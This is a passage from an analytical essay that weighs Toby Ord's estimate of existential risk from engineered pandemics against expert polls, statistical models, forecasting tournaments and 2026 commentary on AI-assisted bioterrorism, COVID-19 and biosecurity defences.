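| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants thought natural pandemics were more likely than engineered ones to kill a million people, but that engineered ones were 40 times more likely to kill everyone. Dividing the medians suggests that they gave an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people roughly a 1 in 5 chance of ending in extinction, and a natural one about 1 in 100. This is close to the reasoning about intent in Ord's book, which came out twelve years later.

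The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned of several likely biases. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also worry about them more than most. The 2% result shows that Ord's figure was not unusual in his circle, but does not independently confirm that figure.

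Millett and Snyder-Beattie used this poll as the first of three models. For the second, they started from the American risk assessment, which put the chance of a global pandemic from an accident in American research at 0.002% to 0.1% per year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an existential risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million per year.

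Their third model extrapolates a power law from past violence. For chemical and biological terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is about x^(−0.5), so the chance that it kills more than 5 billion is about 0.000014. If there is one attack a year, and an attack this large has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for war uses an exponent of −0.41 and assumes that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the very worst wars. The resulting risk is 5 in 10 million per year.

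Over a century, these figures compare with Fodor's and Ord's as follows.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Extinction | 1 in 500,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research model | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, power law | Extinction | 1 in 20,000 (war), 1 in 7,100 (terrorism) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's poll | Extinction, by 2100 | 1 in 50 |
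| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 30 |

Ord's figure is at least 200 times higher than anything in the two calculated models. Thorstad emphasizes this gap and doubts that even the lower numbers have credible support. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that models built on historical data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that could give many people access to advanced weapons. They left it out because any number for it would have been far more contentious. Their models therefore give roughly the risk without Ord's central argument, which has to account for nearly all of his 1 in 30.

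### The missing derivation

Ord says in the book that his probabilities draw on more knowledge of each risk than he could fit in a short chapter. Fodor found this unsatisfactory in a book of over 400 pages, because readers cannot check reasoning that the book leaves out.

Part of the explanation is information hazards, true facts that could help someone do harm if published. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these distort debate. When a sceptic explains why a pathogen couldn't kill everyone and asks how anyone would get round the obstacles, one has to hope that nobody answers. People therefore share reasons for reassurance freely but keep some reasons for alarm private. One commenter was uneasy that Fodor had published a list of obstacles at all, and hoped that he had shown it to somebody knowledgeable first.

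Some arguments may be too dangerous to publish, so an objection with no published reply may still have an answer. But secrecy also shields bad arguments from criticism, and outsiders can't tell whether an argument was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is weak. Ord himself warned against taking such claims on trust. By that standard, readers have little reason to share any confidence he bases on material he left out.

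Information hazards also don't explain why Ord left out the arithmetic. He broke down his estimate for nuclear war, and he could have done the same here without revealing anything about biology. He could have given the expected number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the share of the risk due to collapse. Readers still couldn't have checked his reasons for the chance of success, but they would have known which number they disagreed with.

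How much the gap matters depends on the probability one starts with. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Fodor points to the long history of failed predictions of the end of the world. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Koehler asked Ord whether great uncertainty calls for a conservative starting probability. Ord said no, because although a deliberately sceptical stance may be useful in science, for example to guard against false positives or bias, it is "just not how rationality behaves", and one should try to be realistic about everything. He added that where evidence is scarce, reasonable people may start with different probabilities and never converge.

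Ord's example was AI, where he could start from surveys in which researchers gave even odds of machines overtaking humans this century. He gave Wiblin and colleagues no comparable starting point for pandemics. The failed prophecies Fodor cites are the kind of false positives that Ord said might justify some scepticism, although no one would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

The commenter calebp wanted Thorstad to state his own starting probability and show how the evidence should change it, though calebp later called this request unreasonable. Moving from 1 in 100 to Ord's 1 in 30 requires evidence about 3.4 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. From 1 in 10,000, the evidence must be about 345 times as likely, and from 1 in a million, about 34,000 times. Ord's public arguments about intent and wider access might well justify a factor of three or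 four, but it is hard to see how they could justify several hundred without some estimate of how often an attempt would succeed.

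## Ord's updates and the evidence from 2021 to 2026

Ord finished writing *The Precipice* before the first cases of COVID-19, so its chapter on pandemics does not cover the biggest one in a century. The pandemic later gave him a good deal of evidence about how well people defend themselves, but much weaker evidence about how easily somebody could make a pathogen that threatens everyone.

### Two statements from 2021

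*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) recommends how the British government should handle extreme risks, which range from disasters that kill a tenth of humanity to existential catastrophe. It repeats Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for total existential risk. For biological threats, it recommends one public body in charge of preparedness and a council that brings together bioscientists and security officials. It also proposes screening all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens and offering a prize for clinical metagenomics, which identifies an infection by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample.

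The first three measures would cost about £5 million in the first year. Ord and his co-authors put the cost of COVID-19 to Britain at more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, so the measures would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of another such loss by 1 in 60,000. Even someone who rejects Ord's 1 in 30 estimate could find them worthwhile on that basis. Piers Millett contributed to the biosecurity chapter, although two of his models with Snyder-Beattie had given existential risks at least 200 times lower than Ord's.

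A month later, in the podcast interview *How can we save the world?* (Clearer Thinking, 2021), Ord again discussed how human activity helps ordinary pandemics spread. Before ships crossed the Atlantic, the people of the Americas were isolated from those of Africa, Europe and Asia, so no single outbreak could have reached everyone. Diseases now travel much faster, but so does news, and Ord wondered whether the ratio of the two speeds might matter more than either speed alone.

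He also said it was "very plausible" that more existential risk comes from the collapse of civilisation than from extinction, because collapse is easier to cause. He was discussing existential risk in general, and he sympathised with people who doubt that a collapse of any depth is both likely enough and hard enough to recover from. If this is also true of engineered pandemics, his estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk implies a chance of extinction below 1 in 60.

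### COVID-19 and the verdict of 2024

*The Precipice Revisited*, the text of a talk Ord gave at an effective altruism conference in February 2024, describes how the risks had changed. Ord says that COVID-19 was not an existential risk, but he thought it had exposed serious weaknesses. In *The Precipice* he had expected people to unite against a clear and present danger. They did so for a few months, then split along the usual national and political lines. He had also held the World Health Organization and the CDC, the main American public health agency, in very high regard, and felt that neither lived up to it. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had withered over decades without being tested.

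*Future Proof* had described a "social immune response" to COVID-19 that the government should use before it faded. By 2024 Ord thought the response had been weaker than expected from the start. Biosecurity specialists had prepared for a cycle of panic and neglect and planned how to protect the new money once the panic passed, but the panic never came. Britain spent disappointingly little on defence against future pandemics, and the United States did even worse.

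In 2020 Ord halved his estimate of total risk because he expected humanity to respond as dangers became obvious. COVID-19 is the best test of that expectation so far, at least for pandemics, and the response was poor. If he also halved his figure for engineered pandemics for the same reason, undoing that would raise it from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 15, though Ord did not spell out this implication.

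Gain-of-function research also continued much as before. Ord said that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and that he was surprised by how little people seemed to care, given that the disease may have killed more than 25 million. He called gain-of-function research one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most in the book. In 2020, though, he had told Wiblin and colleagues that it contributed little to his 1 in 30 estimate. The two statements are consistent only if "extreme" pandemics include ones that humanity survives.

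Twenty-five million deaths is about 0.3% of the world's population, so even a proven leak would mainly be evidence about how often accidents start pandemics. That rate is poorly known. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, by Williams, Lewis and colleagues, notes that there is little data on how often laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse happen or how much harm they do.

Vaccine development was the best news. By Ord's account, developing a vaccine had typically taken decades and never less than ten years. Experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several quite different ones were ready within a single year. When a disease is too contagious for changes in behaviour to suppress, ending the pandemic eventually depends on a vaccine, and all other measures only gain time until one is ready.

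Ord was also excited about two technologies that could provide that time. One is metagenomic sequencing. He argued that if China had used it widely in 2019, its doctors would have seen that they were dealing with a new relative of SARS and would probably have acted fast. Laboratories could also sample waste water or airport air and look for any unfamiliar sequence whose numbers were growing exponentially, perhaps before anyone had symptoms. The other technology cleans indoor air. COVID-19 spread surprisingly little on aeroplanes, largely because of their filtration, and offices and schools could install similar systems or use germ-killing ultraviolet light.

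He liked both because they work against unfamiliar pathogens, including engineered ones, and require little effort from the public. They also help against colds and flu, and research on them doesn't help attackers. But they protect people only where they are installed, so in 2024 they were mostly a reason to expect lower risk later.

Ord did not give his audience new estimates. He said he had rounded the original ones, and none of the risks had moved far enough to change them. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics, as for AI, he saw "lots of changes, but no clear direction".

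If the neighbouring figures on Ord's scale are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, then a rounded estimate of 1 in 30 covers anything from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 55. The risk could have doubled, for example from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20, without changing the rounded figure.

### A tournament with a narrower question

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) made forecasts, argued with one another and forecast again. The specialists' median estimate for extinction by engineered pathogens was about 1%, the figure JWS cited against Thorstad. The superforecasters put the chance far lower, and months of argument did little to close the gap.

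The specialists seem to have given less than a third of Ord's figure, but their question covered only extinction, not permanent collapse, and stopped at 2100. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over his hundred years, about 2.7 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, and a 1.7% chance of permanent collapse would make the two estimates agree. Collapse would then be the larger part of the risk, which Ord had found plausible in 2021. The same adjustment would reconcile his figure with the superforecasters' only if nearly all of his risk were collapse. The superforecasters' track records deserve some weight, but nobody has a record of forecasting events eighty years away.

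### Whether AI is widening access

Ord said in 2024 that language models such as ChatGPT speed up the democratisation of biotechnology that already worried him, without changing the kind of risk that engineered pandemics pose. He expected them to raise the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. He saw no direct effect on existential risk from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has added 200 million protein structures to the about 50,000 that biologists knew when he wrote the book.

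There is now decent evidence for part of his claim. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that AI models outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes trials from May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic then activated AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards.

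Answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out, so these results may overstate the practical help. They also omit the most important number for Ord's estimate, which is an attacker's chance of success without AI. If AI multiplied that chance by 2.53, a chance of 1 in 100 would become about 1 in 40, which would be alarming, while a chance of 1 in a million would become about 1 in 400,000.

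Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude to help them enhance pathogens or toxins. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), adds that one of them wanted help with a grant application. Grant applicants usually have institutional backing, so that case, at least, looks more like a state programme or reckless research than like the lone attackers to whom Ord gave most of the risk.

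Researchers have also used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these viruses worked in the laboratory, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. This weakens any claim that AI cannot design a working virus in principle, but it falls far short of designing one that infects people, let alone one that could end civilisation.

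A would-be attacker also needs materials, which is why *Future Proof* called for screening of DNA synthesis. A Belfer Center report calls screening a major gap in the United States, where existing frameworks improve it for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. The report also finds that health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, the problem Ord hoped metagenomic sequencing would solve.

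Defences may be weakening in other ways. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software improves quickly while physical protection has to be built and installed. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) lists a "hollowed-out" American public health sector among the reasons for concern. It also notes that experts hotly debate the size of the risk from laboratory mishaps.

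People who build AI seem to share Ord's worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists ask in private say a killer pathogen worries them most, though Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* predicts that AI will lower barriers for malicious people and warns of a global biological catastrophe. Neither source gives a probability, and humanity could recover from most global catastrophes. The tests and misuse reports measure what AI can do and what people ask of it, but estimating the chance of existential catastrophe also requires the chance that an attempt would succeed, which they don't provide.

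### The Lancet Commission

On 11 October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment of 17 threats to health this century. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the commission judged that two of them had "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and "malicious AI, including using AI to create new bioweapons". The commission placed natural pandemics in a lower tier with obesity, air pollution and twelve other threats, although the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* says that such pandemics could exceed the impact of COVID-19.

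So a large group of health researchers has ranked deliberate misuse above natural disease as a threat to human survival, as Ord did. The commission also left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century, which suggests that it thinks malicious AI is more likely than either. But unlike Ord's category, the commission's includes AI harms unrelated to biology and leaves out laboratory accidents and attacks made without AI.

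Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) includes a statement that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low". The statement gives no figure and does not endorse anything like Ord's 1 in 30.

The commission did estimate avoidable harm, in years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to 凤凰网, the total up to 2100 is about 10.4 billion years for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The nuclear total includes 133 million deaths, or roughly 70 years lost per death. At the same rate, malicious AI would cause about 150 million deaths, just under 2% of humanity. This estimate doesn't give a probability of extinction, because it could describe either a single scenario that nearly everyone survives or an average over many possible futures, which could include a small chance that everyone dies.

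The commission also excluded mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. That is sensible for a health assessment, but Ord's hundred-year estimate has to include technologies that don't exist yet, and much of his disagreement with his critics comes from including them.

### Designers against evolution

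The same month, *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (Esvelt, 2026) applied Ord's argument about intent to defence. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist who helped to invent gene drives, one of Ord's examples of a technique that students soon copied. He argues that medical defences which usually work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker, who can study them and design around them. If he is right, the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines is less reassuring than it looked in 2024. His objection applies less to clean air and metagenomic sequencing, which don't depend on knowing the pathogen beforehand.

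Esvelt also notes that the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon while accepting that its use in war would probably harm Soviet citizens too. This partly answers Koehler and Fodor, who doubted that a state would want a weapon that could spread back to its own people. The answer is only partial because the Soviet Union could vaccinate against smallpox, and accepting some casualties at home is very different from building a weapon that nobody could stop.

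The sharpest exchange was between Noah Smith, an economics blogger, and a biologist. Smith's *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026) imagines a teenager who uses AI to obtain and release several engineered viruses. About a tenth of humanity survives, and civilisation falls back to the Stone Age. Smith gives AI-enabled bioterrorism a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation, "off the top of my head", but doesn't say over what period.

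Smith's 10% is three times Ord's estimate, but Ord counts a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers. Given the range of recovery estimates Ord reported in 2020, Smith's 10% would become an existential risk of between 0.01% and 9%. Smith's scenario leaves some 800 million people alive, and he asserts without argument that they could not sustain civilisation.

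His argument about vaccines is stronger. Even if AI designed one within hours, health services would still have to deliver it, and distributing the COVID-19 vaccines took months.

*AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally. Wilke accepts that somebody might one day kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he is "quite confident" that nobody needs to worry about millions of deaths for at least a few decades. Like Fodor, he argues that severity trades off against ease of spread, citing seasonal flu and bird flu. He adds that AI cannot overcome this trade-off by reasoning alone, because nobody has done the basic experiments that such a design would require.

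The point about experiments is strong against Smith's teenager but weaker against a state that could run them. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy, told 80,000 Hours that "we can do worse than nature", just as engineers make materials stronger than any found in nature. The analogy shows that evolution sets no general limit on what people can design, but a pandemic pathogen, unlike a material, also has to keep spreading from person to person.

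Wilke goes further and suggests that COVID-19 was close to the worst a virus could do, because it was severe enough to kill millions yet mild enough in most people that they ignored it and passed it on. But the 1918 influenza killed about 3% of humanity by the estimate Ord gave in 2021, roughly ten times the share that COVID-19 killed. Medicine has improved since then, which strengthens our defences but doesn't limit how dangerous a virus can be.

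Wilke recommends surveillance, faster vaccines, new antivirals and cleaner indoor air, which is close to Ord's list from 2024. Their forecasts also disagree less than they seem to, because Wilke is confident only about the next few decades and Ord's period runs to about 2120. If there were no risk until 2056, and Ord's 1 in 30 were otherwise right and evenly spread, a risk of about 1 in 47 would remain, or more if most of the danger comes late in the century.
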